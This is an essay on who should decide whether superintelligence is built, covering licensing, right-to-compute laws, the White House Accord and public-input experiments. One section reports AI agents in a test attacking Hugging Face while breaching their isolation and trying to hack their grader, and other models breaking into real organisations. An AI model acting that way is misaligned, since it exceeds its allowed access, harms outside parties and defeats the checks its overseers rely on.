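One way to get better judgement from the public is to ask fewer people and give them more time. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, point out that ordinary polls collect ready-made opinions on options that somebody else has chosen. In a deliberative poll, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, a representative sample of the public studies and debates a question, and the organisers poll the members before and after. In a sample of 500, each member has enough influence on the result to make learning about the question worthwhile.

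The result shows what the public would think if it had studied the question, which may differ from what it thinks now. The members still choose from a fixed set of options, and citizens who took no part may reject their answer. Revel and Pénigaud also argue that there is no single collective will for the right method to find. If they are right, whoever chooses the method partly determines the answer. The competence argument is therefore a good reason to avoid a snap referendum on AI, but a much weaker reason to exclude the public from the decision.

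### The cost of asking permission

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, defends permissionless innovation, a general freedom to develop new technology without prior approval. His *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) contrasts this with the precautionary principle, which usually amounts to requiring prior approval. He calls that the "mother, may I" approach in the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*. The harms of requiring approval include fewer new products, higher prices, slower growth and fewer jobs. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can name the patients whom an uninvented drug would have cured.

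The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that people learn which technologies are safe largely by using them and correcting mistakes. A developer that must know the result before starting can't start, and the dangers that the technology might have removed continue to hurt people. Thierer's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) recalls Wilbur Wright's remark that anyone who wanted perfect safety could sit on a fence and watch the birds. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, has applied Wildavsky's book to AI.

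Delay does economic as well as medical harm. Suppose AI would raise annual growth from 2% to 3% and a veto postpones this by ten years. Income in every year after the delay would then be about 9% lower than without the veto, since (1.02 ÷ 1.03)^10 ≈ 0.91.

The technology think tank ITIF (2026) made this kind of argument on 3 September against the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had just announced. Its president, Daniel Castro, said that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families, and that China would not stop. He called AI's benefits tangible and many of the gravest risks speculative, and wanted safety research to proceed alongside development. However, the tangible benefits come from existing models. The benefits of superintelligence are as speculative as its dangers because it does not exist yet.

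Opponents of prior approval usually want courts to deal with harm after it happens. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, warned OpenAI and Anthropic that they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. He told them to stop pretending that they need a regulatory approval process that supersedes that liability.

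Liability can discourage ordinary carelessness, but it is a poor deterrent to catastrophe. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and even a smaller disaster could cause more damage than a company can pay for. If a court values a life at $10 million, a company worth $1 trillion would owe its entire value after 100,000 deaths, and liability would give it no additional reason to prevent deaths beyond that number.

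Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, makes a similar objection to Thierer's whole approach, arguing that trial and error can't handle a risk if nobody survives the first error. Thierer quotes this objection and partly accepts it. He would allow some precautionary rules for lethal autonomous weapons and pervasive police use of facial recognition, but he resists extending them to AI in general, partly because he thinks people use the term "existential risk" too loosely.

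Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that the precautionary principle gives little guidance on which activities to restrict, because it starts from uncertainty about the risks. This is a serious difficulty for anyone drafting a veto law.

### The evidence from nuclear power

Critics of regulation often use nuclear power as an example. Thierer cites the engineer J. Storrs Hall, who claimed in *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2021) that regulation "clobbered the learning curve", meaning that it stopped builders from improving and lowering their costs with practice.

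Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found in 2016 that the cost of building reactors in the United States rose steeply from the late 1960s, while South Korea's costs fell. South Korea also licensed its reactors, but it kept building similar designs, which may explain more of the difference than the need for permission does. In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the cost of an American reactor's containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules explained only part of the increase. Workers on site had also become much less productive. New orders had collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, as demand for electricity grew more slowly and borrowing became expensive.

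There is better evidence that doing without nuclear power can kill people. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that Germany's nuclear phase-out caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly through increased air pollution from coal plants. Peter Lang calculated in 2017 that faster nuclear growth could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths worldwide, but he made the bolder assumption that the early fall in costs and pace of building would have continued for decades.

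Thierer is right that refusing a technology can have victims whom nobody counts, but the evidence does not show that requiring permission caused most of nuclear power's decline. American utilities also needed federal permits during the boom of the 1960s. Builders had good reason to complain about requirements that changed during construction, but a permit system can settle its requirements before construction starts. The comparison between nuclear power and AI is also limited, because even a terrible reactor accident leaves most of the world able to learn from it.

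### Political abuse of a licensing power

A government that can refuse permission can ask for favours in return for granting it. In September 1972, President Nixon, angry at the Washington Post's reporting on Watergate, said privately that the company would have trouble renewing its television licences. Challengers, some with ties to Nixon, soon contested the licences of its Florida stations. The Post kept them after a long and expensive defence. An AI licence could give officials similar leverage over what chatbots tell millions of people about politics, even without a written order to censor.

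Many critics saw the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 as an example of this danger. Ball points out in *Leviathan Waking* that the shutdown contradicted the administration's rejection of mandatory licensing ten days earlier. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says the Commerce Department reportedly gave the company as little as 90 minutes to comply. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and litigation followed. Ball describes the company as a political enemy of the administration, partly by its own choice, and notes that it supports Democratic candidates. Thierer wrote in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's first priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic".

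The motive is hard to prove. A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that officials imposed the export controls as a last resort, after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate. Officials also had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 that month, so Anthropic was not the only target.

The evidence that the process was arbitrary is stronger. Ball wrote that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a company had to do to get approval. The administration later drew up a testing framework but had not released it publicly by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Juan Londono (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts constitutionally protected expression at risk.

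A government could also use its veto power to control who gets the best AI. According to thezvi's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the White House had refused to let Anthropic give more companies access to its Mythos model even before the Fable order. The European Union wanted access for important European firms, and thezvi wondered whether the refusal was about security or hostility to Europe. A government that wanted to avoid elections could go as far as approving powerful systems for its own police and army while denying them to everyone else.

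Officials did all of this without a licensing statute, so the companies faced constraints even without Congress's involvement. Neil Chilson, whom thezvi cites, warns that informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour well-connected insiders. This leads thezvi to favour a formal system that is hard to abuse and covers only the leading labs' largest models.

De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that, under its export rules for encryption, the US government published the key lengths that brought a product under control but kept its assessment methods secret. An AI law could likewise publish the thresholds for review, set deadlines, and require reasons that a court can examine. It would also have to stop officials from bypassing it, for example by using export controls against a model that had passed review. Otherwise, the law would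 only add another way to punish a company.

### Right-to-compute laws

Some opponents want to limit the government's power before it grows. Montana's governor signed the Right to Compute Act on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The James Madison Institute, which supports such laws, calls the act the first of its kind in the world.

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) lets government restrict the private ownership or use of computing resources for lawful purposes only where the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The interest must be of the highest order, and there must be no less restrictive way to achieve it. The act lists qualifying interests, including protecting children from harmful deepfakes and stopping nuisances that data centres create.

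Advocates of consent want developers to bear the burden of proof, but the law makes the government show that a restriction is necessary. Preventing a catastrophe would surely count as a compelling interest, but the state might struggle to show that stopping a particular training run was necessary to prevent it.

In practice the act is a small obstacle to a national veto, because it binds only state and local government and expressly does not override federal law. A later Montana legislature could also repeal it. The act protects only lawful purposes, so the state might try to get around it by making it a crime to train superintelligence, although a court could apply the same test to that law. The bill became more favorable to the industry before it passed. An earlier version of its title called for a way to shut down critical infrastructure that AI controls, but the final act requires only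 a risk management policy.

### How much new power a ban would need

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, think the fear of state power is misplaced. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on their book's website, they argue that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, so forbidding one more line of research would be a "drop in the bucket". Leading models still need large data centres, so inspectors could watch those and leave ordinary people alone. The ban would also apply to governments, so it would not hand them the technology. This answers the worry that officials would keep the best AI for themselves, provided the ban applies to military programmes in practice.

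Sanders and Casar's bill would still give the government considerable power over companies. According to Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, an agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. A company that broke the law would face what the summary calls "the corporate death penalty", and a person could face up to 20 years in prison. The summary compares these prison terms with the existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

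Enforcement might also have to become more intrusive over time. Researchers at the research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued for ten years, the requirement would halve 15 times, and a result that now takes 10^26 operations would take about 3 × 10^21. A single chip performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second could do that in about three months, so inspectors could not find such a project by looking for large data centres.

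Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI development on a laptop may become possible, but reply that humanity doesn't have to allow the research that would lead to it. Without that research, the halvings would slow or stop. But the ban would then have to cover work on better algorithms, and perhaps better chips, as well as giant training runs. Algorithms are ideas that people can publish, so banning them raises the free-speech problem that Londono worries about. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a ban needs little new power is convincing for today's large projects, but less so for a ban meant to last decades.

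### Which vetoes the arguments rule out

Only the arguments from permissionless innovation and distrust of the state apply to every veto, and only in their strictest forms. Someone who thinks any advance restraint does more harm than good must reject a veto on superintelligence along with the rest. Thierer does not go quite that far, since he allows precaution for some dangerous uses. Someone who thinks no government can be trusted with the power must reject even a narrow statute, but should also want officials to lose the export-control powers they used in June.

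The pluralist and competence arguments count mainly against badly designed vetoes. Masley's argument is against letting a majority forbid a chatbot because it dislikes the people who use it, and he would accept public control over weapons-like risks. Brennan would object to an uninformed electorate blocking a model, but his principles would allow a tested panel to block it. The record of June 2026 mostly supports the narrower complaint about abuse, that officials acted without published criteria. If Congress could pass a statute with fixed thresholds, deadlines and court review, that would address much of the complaint.

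## The case for leaving the decision to developers, with public input

The leading AI companies and the Trump administration mostly hold that the developers of powerful AI should decide whether to go ahead with it. They accept some supervision, most of it voluntary so far. An early version of this view is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They proposed an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency that could inspect any project above a set level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict deployment. Projects below that level would need no licence. The leading developers might also agree to limit how fast AI improves each year.

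The founders proposed that people around the world "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI systems", although they did not yet know how to design a process for this. Bounds and defaults are rules about how a system behaves, such as which requests it refuses. They matter only once somebody has decided to build the system, and the founders had made that decision themselves. They expected superintelligence to make the world much better, and thought that stopping it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" because it gets cheaper to build each year and more groups are trying. A ban would need something like global surveillance and might still fail.

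This argument is hard to reconcile with the authority they proposed. An agency that could find every project above the threshold and slow it down could also stop it. If falling costs would eventually make a ban unenforceable, they would also make it impossible to enforce a limit on how fast projects advance.

### Why the builders might decide better

Developers know more about their models than anyone else and can act on that knowledge within hours. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worries that AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the years it can take Congress to pass a law. He also thinks that laws written in 2023 or 2024 might well have missed the real dangers, because nobody yet knew what form they would take.

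Some people who want more democracy in AI see reasons to make the companies' own decisions more democratic. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, point out that developers are closer to the relevant facts and can decide faster than regulators. Governments may also be undemocratic, and a company's decisions can affect people in countries whose governments have no authority over it. Ovadya and colleagues still want governments to act, but don't want legitimacy to depend on the slowest institution.

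Amodei also argues that if one company adopts a good safety practice, people who care about safety will prefer to work there, and its rivals will copy the practice to keep up. He calls this a "race to the top". In September 2026, for example, he promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. But Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks even the best practices on offer are far from good enough.

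Another problem is that several developers are deciding at once, and a dangerous system gets built if any one of them goes ahead. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Suppose six developers consider the same dangerous design, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one builds it is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. A single regulator with the same error rate would have a 10% chance of approving it.

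The regulator would also block a safe design 10% of the time, while all six developers would wrongly reject one only once in a million. Leaving the decision to developers therefore makes sense if losing a good technology is worse than releasing an unsafe one. It makes less sense for superintelligence, where many developers say a mistake could be catastrophic. In practice, developers use similar tests and read the same research, so their errors would overlap and the chance that at least one approves an unsafe design would be below 47%, though commercial pressure would tend to raise it.

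### What the developers want from government

The companies now ask for more government involvement than this view seems to need. In his June essay, Amodei compared frontier models to airliners and proposed that qualified outsiders test every model above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If a model failed, the government could block or reverse its release, with protections against political favouritism.

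Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and argued that companies must slow down. Since the summer, he wrote, AI had been improving much faster because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

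1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks a pause would have been pointless in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares experimenting on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can teach researchers a great deal, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This fits Arrow and Fisher's point that delay is worthwhile only if people learn something from it. He also welcomes the time a slower pace would give for public deliberation, but none of his three steps gives the public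 a decision to make. He calls the second step "Democratic Coordination", but "democratic" describes the countries where the companies operate.

On 9 September OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). In June the company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had said that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions" (Fortune, 2026).

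In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement and to pace frontier development more generally. But he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

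Amodei would let the government veto a particular model but leave the company to judge whether the whole project is worth the risk. His June proposal also limits the veto to four dangers. A voter's fear that AGI would destroy her livelihood or weaken self-government would not be grounds for a veto. Amodei takes lasting job loss seriously, but his remedies are wage insurance, incentives for companies to keep staff and perhaps a universal basic income.

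### Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration has asked for much less than Amodei wants. The president signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with the developers. It works as follows:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
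2. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The framework does not let the government refuse a release. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. An earlier draft had a longer review period, which companies reportedly feared would delay their products. The Washington Times (2026) reported that OpenAI supported the order, and that Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and Sacks had opposed the draft.

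The Washington Times also said that the order explicitly prohibits mandatory licensing, but the order states only that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence. A later section preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. The export controls on Fable 5 therefore went against the order's evident purpose but probably not its text, and developers could not rely on the order for protection.

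Officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House in early August to settle the framework. The officials kept it private, and smaller developers complained, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Voters can't judge whether rules are strict enough if they aren't allowed to read them.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies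 over regulating them.

IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the Accord's underlying principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company promised four layers of control. Officials met the signatories again on 3 December, and they agreed on dates for putting these layers in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

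| What each company promised | Who does the work | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on models in training and in use, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers and unintended hacking | The company's staff | Announce a process by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| A team that checks whether these controls work | The company's staff | 31 December 2026 |
| Independent assessments of the controls | An outside auditor or evaluator that the company hires | 31 December 2026 |
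| Oversight of all this, and of repairs | An independent committee of the company's board | First meeting by 31 January 2027 |

None of these dates has arrived, so nobody can say how well the system works, but its design has clear gaps. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and the companies set the standards among themselves. The Accord requires the companies to fix problems but doesn't name any result that would oblige them to stop training or withhold a model. It also doesn't appear to cover the rest of the industry, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes.

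A company that breaks its promises under the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", faces no formal penalty. It may face some indirect legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, can act against companies that deceive the public. The commission is already investigating several AI developers for unfair or deceptive practices. It would have a fairly simple case against a company that advertised its audits and then skipped them, but it would find it much harder to punish one that held the audits, read a bad result and carried on.

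The Accord allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" one day. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Trump has also set up the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027, 120 days after he announced it. The Accord gives the public no role beyond having confidence in the result.

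### Experiments in public input

Some developers have tried to find the democratic process that OpenAI's founders said they did not know how to design. In May 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI program offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in letting the public set rules for AI. The program received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. OpenAI said at the outset that the results would not bind it, at least for now.

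One of the winning teams published its method in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), by Andrew Konya, Lisa Schirch and colleagues. Members of the American public discussed online how a chatbot should handle a sensitive subject. Software found points that people from different groups agreed on, and GPT-4 turned these into draft rules. Experts and members of the public revised the draft before a final vote. The team did this for medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Between 75% and 81% of participants supported the resulting rules. A round took two weeks and cost about $10,000, with more than 1,500 participants.

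These numbers weaken the argument that public decisions are too slow for AI. A two-week process would fit inside the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows for the government's preview of a model. But deciding whether a model is safe to release would take people much longer than discussing how a chatbot should talk about vaccines, because they would need to obtain and understand test results that the developer holds, rather than use what they already know.

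OpenAI later sought public views on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, then accepted some of the changes their answers suggested and declined others.

Anthropic went as far as training a model on the public's rules in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. The company normally trains its models to follow a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. In 2023, it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to have about 1,000 Americans propose principles and vote on one another's through an online platform called Polis. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, kept the statements with broad support across groups of voters, reworded them as principles, and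 trained a research model on the list.

About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues reported in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that a model trained on the public's principles was about as good at language and mathematics as one trained on the company's, and showed less social bias. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic used only one of the public's principles in training a deployed model. According to the documentation for Claude 3, that principle was about respecting disability rights.

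### How much power the experiments handed over

Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels scale measures how much of a decision has been given to a democratic process by a "unilateral authority", such as a company that can make the decision alone. The table applies the levels to a hypothetical decision about releasing a model.

| Level | Who decides on release |
|---|---|
| L0 | The company decides alone |
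| L1 | The company consults a public body when it likes, on questions it chooses, and interprets the answer |
| L2 | The public body produces a complete decision, which stands unless the company overrules it by a procedure fixed beforehand |
| L3 | The public body's decision binds the company if it is feasible |
| L4 | A binding process starts automatically, for example whenever a model passes a set level of capability |
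| L5 | Public bodies also control when and how such processes take place |

They place Collective Constitutional AI "arguably" at L1. It would have reached L2 if Anthropic had set its rules for accepting or rejecting the public's principles in advance, and L3 if it had promised to adopt them. OpenAI's grants were at most L1 because OpenAI kept the right to ignore the results. In both cases the companies gave up a little power over how a chatbot behaves, but neither asked anyone outside the company whether to build a more capable one, so that decision stayed at L0.

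A company can give up more control than this. Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. Its rulings on individual posts are binding, which Ovadya and colleagues rate as L4. Meta thus gave outsiders more power over individual Facebook posts than OpenAI or Anthropic gave the public over a model. The board's rulings are not very democratic, though, because its members are not a representative sample of the public.

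Ovadya and colleagues think the case for handing over a decision is strongest when it imposes large costs or benefits on others who can't reasonably opt out, such as a decision about the safety standard a powerful model must meet before release. They also warn that a company can move to binding decisions too quickly, since a binding decision by a badly informed group may be worse than good advice. And a company isn't really bound if it can cancel the process after a result it dislikes, so it would need a legal commitment that still holds if the company changes its mind or its management.

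### What the companies did in 2026

Supporters can point out that developers have stopped more than once when no law required it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during a cybersecurity test. An investigation published in August by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Amodei notes that the agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

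On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, the Press Trust of India reported, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after a model in training reached an outside chatbot. Three days after that pause became public, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

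These decisions slowed the companies in a competitive market, so their promises had some effect. But each pause followed an accident, and outsiders relied on the companies to learn what had happened. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th, before anyone had publicly named the attacker. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic's incidents went back to April, so up to three months passed before the public heard of them. If the harm had been irreversible, pausing afterwards would not have helped.

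The companies also wrote the rules for stopping and could rewrite them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its internal safety rules, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped the pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change is understandable, since a pause by one company may only help its rivals. But the new rule lets the company continue when competition is close, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, so OpenAI itself would decide when to resume.

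Musk suggested in September that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would deal with misuse by customers, but not with accidents during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

Outside evaluators have since gained more access. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems. They may publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data and details of how the models are built. This arrangement largely addresses researchers' earlier concern that companies could control reviews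 by restricting what evaluators see and publish.

In Amodei's description, the evaluators check whether the company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess its models. They have no power to stop a training run. If METR published a warning and Anthropic ignored it, customers and investors might leave, but any federal official who wanted to halt the work would again have to use a law written for some other purpose.

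## How strong democratic institutions in Western states are

Doubts about whether Western democracies could use a veto over AI come from several political camps. On the left, Abramsky (2026) cites international ratings in *The Rapid and “Unprecedented” Collapse of American Democracy* to argue that American democracy is failing. On the right, the America First Policy Institute complains in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that the federal government lacked the staff, mandate and technical skill to foresee even AI's growing demand for energy. Rose (2026), who works for IBM and used to work for Meta and the US government, writes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that Americans urgently want action on AI but do not trust the institutions that would have to take it.

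These writers describe different problems. A president may have escaped the checks on his power. Companies' money may count for more than votes. Lawmakers may not understand the technology, and agencies may lack the means to carry out lawmakers' decisions. So many bodies may be able to block decisions that none get made. A country can have one of these problems without the others, and some of them conflict, since no other body can block a president who has escaped every check.

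### Whether checks on power are eroding

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg surveys scholars and country experts and combines their answers into a Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections, civil liberties and checks on the executive. *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), an annual survey by the American nonprofit Freedom House, gives each country 0 to 4 points on each of 25 indicators, for a total of up to 100. The V-Dem scores below come from Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy*.

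| Country | V-Dem, 2015 | V-Dem, 2024 | V-Dem, 2025 | Freedom House, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 81 (down 3) |
| United Kingdom | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 92 (no change) |
| Germany | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 95 (no change) |
| France | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 89 (no change) |

Only the American score fell on both measures in 2025. The decline began before Trump's second term. Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) records a 12-point loss over two decades, under presidents of both parties. The average EU country lost 4 points, according to Democracy Without Borders. V-Dem lists Britain as a new case of democratic decline, but Freedom House's *United Kingdom* (2026) shows no change in its score.

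They also disagree about how far the United States has fallen. V-Dem's score dropped by 24% in a year and Freedom House's by less than 4%. Part of the gap comes from arithmetic. Freedom House adds up its points, but V-Dem gives half the weight in its index to the product of two scores, one for elections and one for liberties and checks. If both scores were 0.8, the index would be 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.72. If both fell to 0.7, a drop of 12.5%, the index would fall to 0.595, a drop of 17%. (V-Dem first adjusts the electoral score, which this example leaves out.)

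The rest of the gap depends on what the experts judged. In Marina Nord, David Altman and colleagues' *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), the steepest American fall is in the score for Congress's ability to restrain the president, which dropped from 0.86 to 0.61 in one year. The experts lowered their rating of congressional oversight, on a scale from 0 to 4, from 3.2 in 2023 to 1.4 in 2025. The courts' score fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.84.

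Ratings like these could fall simply because experts have become more pessimistic. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng tested this in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) using measures that require less judgement, such as how often governments lose elections and whether leaders evade term limits. They found little evidence of a global decline in democracy over the previous decade. Carl Henrik Knutsen and other scholars from the V-Dem project replied that such measures miss much of what democracy involves, and that their own data offered little evidence of growing bias among experts. Little and Meng's finding is also a global average from before 2025, so it does not rule out a sharp decline in one country.

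Some of the American evidence does not depend on opinion. Freedom House reports that the House of Representatives held only 362 votes in 2025, the second-lowest number since 2001, and that its Speaker kept it out of session for 54 days. By Nord and colleagues' count, Trump signed 225 executive orders that year while Congress passed 49 laws, although one of those laws was a very large tax and spending act.

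The midterm elections, however, are evidence that American democratic institutions are still strong. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The president's party lost both chambers, which is the kind of fact that Little and Meng would count. V-Dem Institute (2026) had called the vote a critical test, because its experts rate the quality of American elections only in election years. Congressional oversight may also recover quickly, since Senator Ed Markey has promised a large number of subpoenas.

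A government with weak checks can still block an AI model, as the order against Fable 5 showed. The danger is that a president could ignore an AI law passed by Congress. In 2025 the administration withheld money that Congress had appropriated. It cancelled billions of dollars in foreign aid so late in the budget year that the funds would expire before Congress had to respond, and the Supreme Court let this proceed without ruling on whether it was legal. A president could also paralyse an AI regulator by leaving it short of members. Trump dismissed a Democratic member of the Federal Election Commission without giving a cause, and after two Republicans resigned, the commission had too few members to do much of its work, as Freedom House recounts.

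Many conservatives see presidential control of agencies as a democratic gain, because voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. A Supreme Court majority relied on similar reasoning in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), when it let presidents dismiss the head of a consumer-protection agency at will, so Nord and colleagues are unfair to call the strong form of this view "a fringe constitutional doctrine". Someone who holds this view could accept a presidential veto over AI as fully democratic, but would still have reason to object when a president withholds money that an elected Congress voted to spend.

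### Whether citizens trust their governments

In March 2026, 69% of Americans were dissatisfied with how their democracy was working, according to Pew Research Center. But this figure partly reflects which party is in power. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans who called American democracy a good example for other countries rose from 17% to 38%, while the share of Democrats who said so fell from 22% to 12%. In a 2025 Pew survey, 17% of Americans trusted the government in Washington to do the right thing most of the time.

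Europeans are not much more trusting. In 2023 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, asked people in 30 of its members how much they trusted their national government. About 27% in Britain, 34% in France and 36% in Germany expressed high or moderately high trust, compared with an average of 39%. The United States did not take part.

Distrust makes it harder for people who lose a vote to accept the result, but it does not show that a country can't reach a decision. Rose notes that nearly eight in ten Americans think the government urgently needs to pursue AI regulation, even though many of them distrust the government. He proposes citizens' assemblies and online consultations as a remedy, citing a claim by Taiwan's former digital minister, Audrey Tang, that such innovations helped raise trust in government from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. Taiwan also elected a new government in 2016 and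 handled the early pandemic unusually well, so consultation probably explains only part of the increase.

### Whether money outweighs voters

Critics on the left tend to fear that companies will buy their way out of regulation, which would leave the public without a veto. Critics on the right more often fear that big companies will buy regulation that shuts out smaller rivals, such as a licensing system that only a few large developers can get through. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking such regulation by frightening people about AI.

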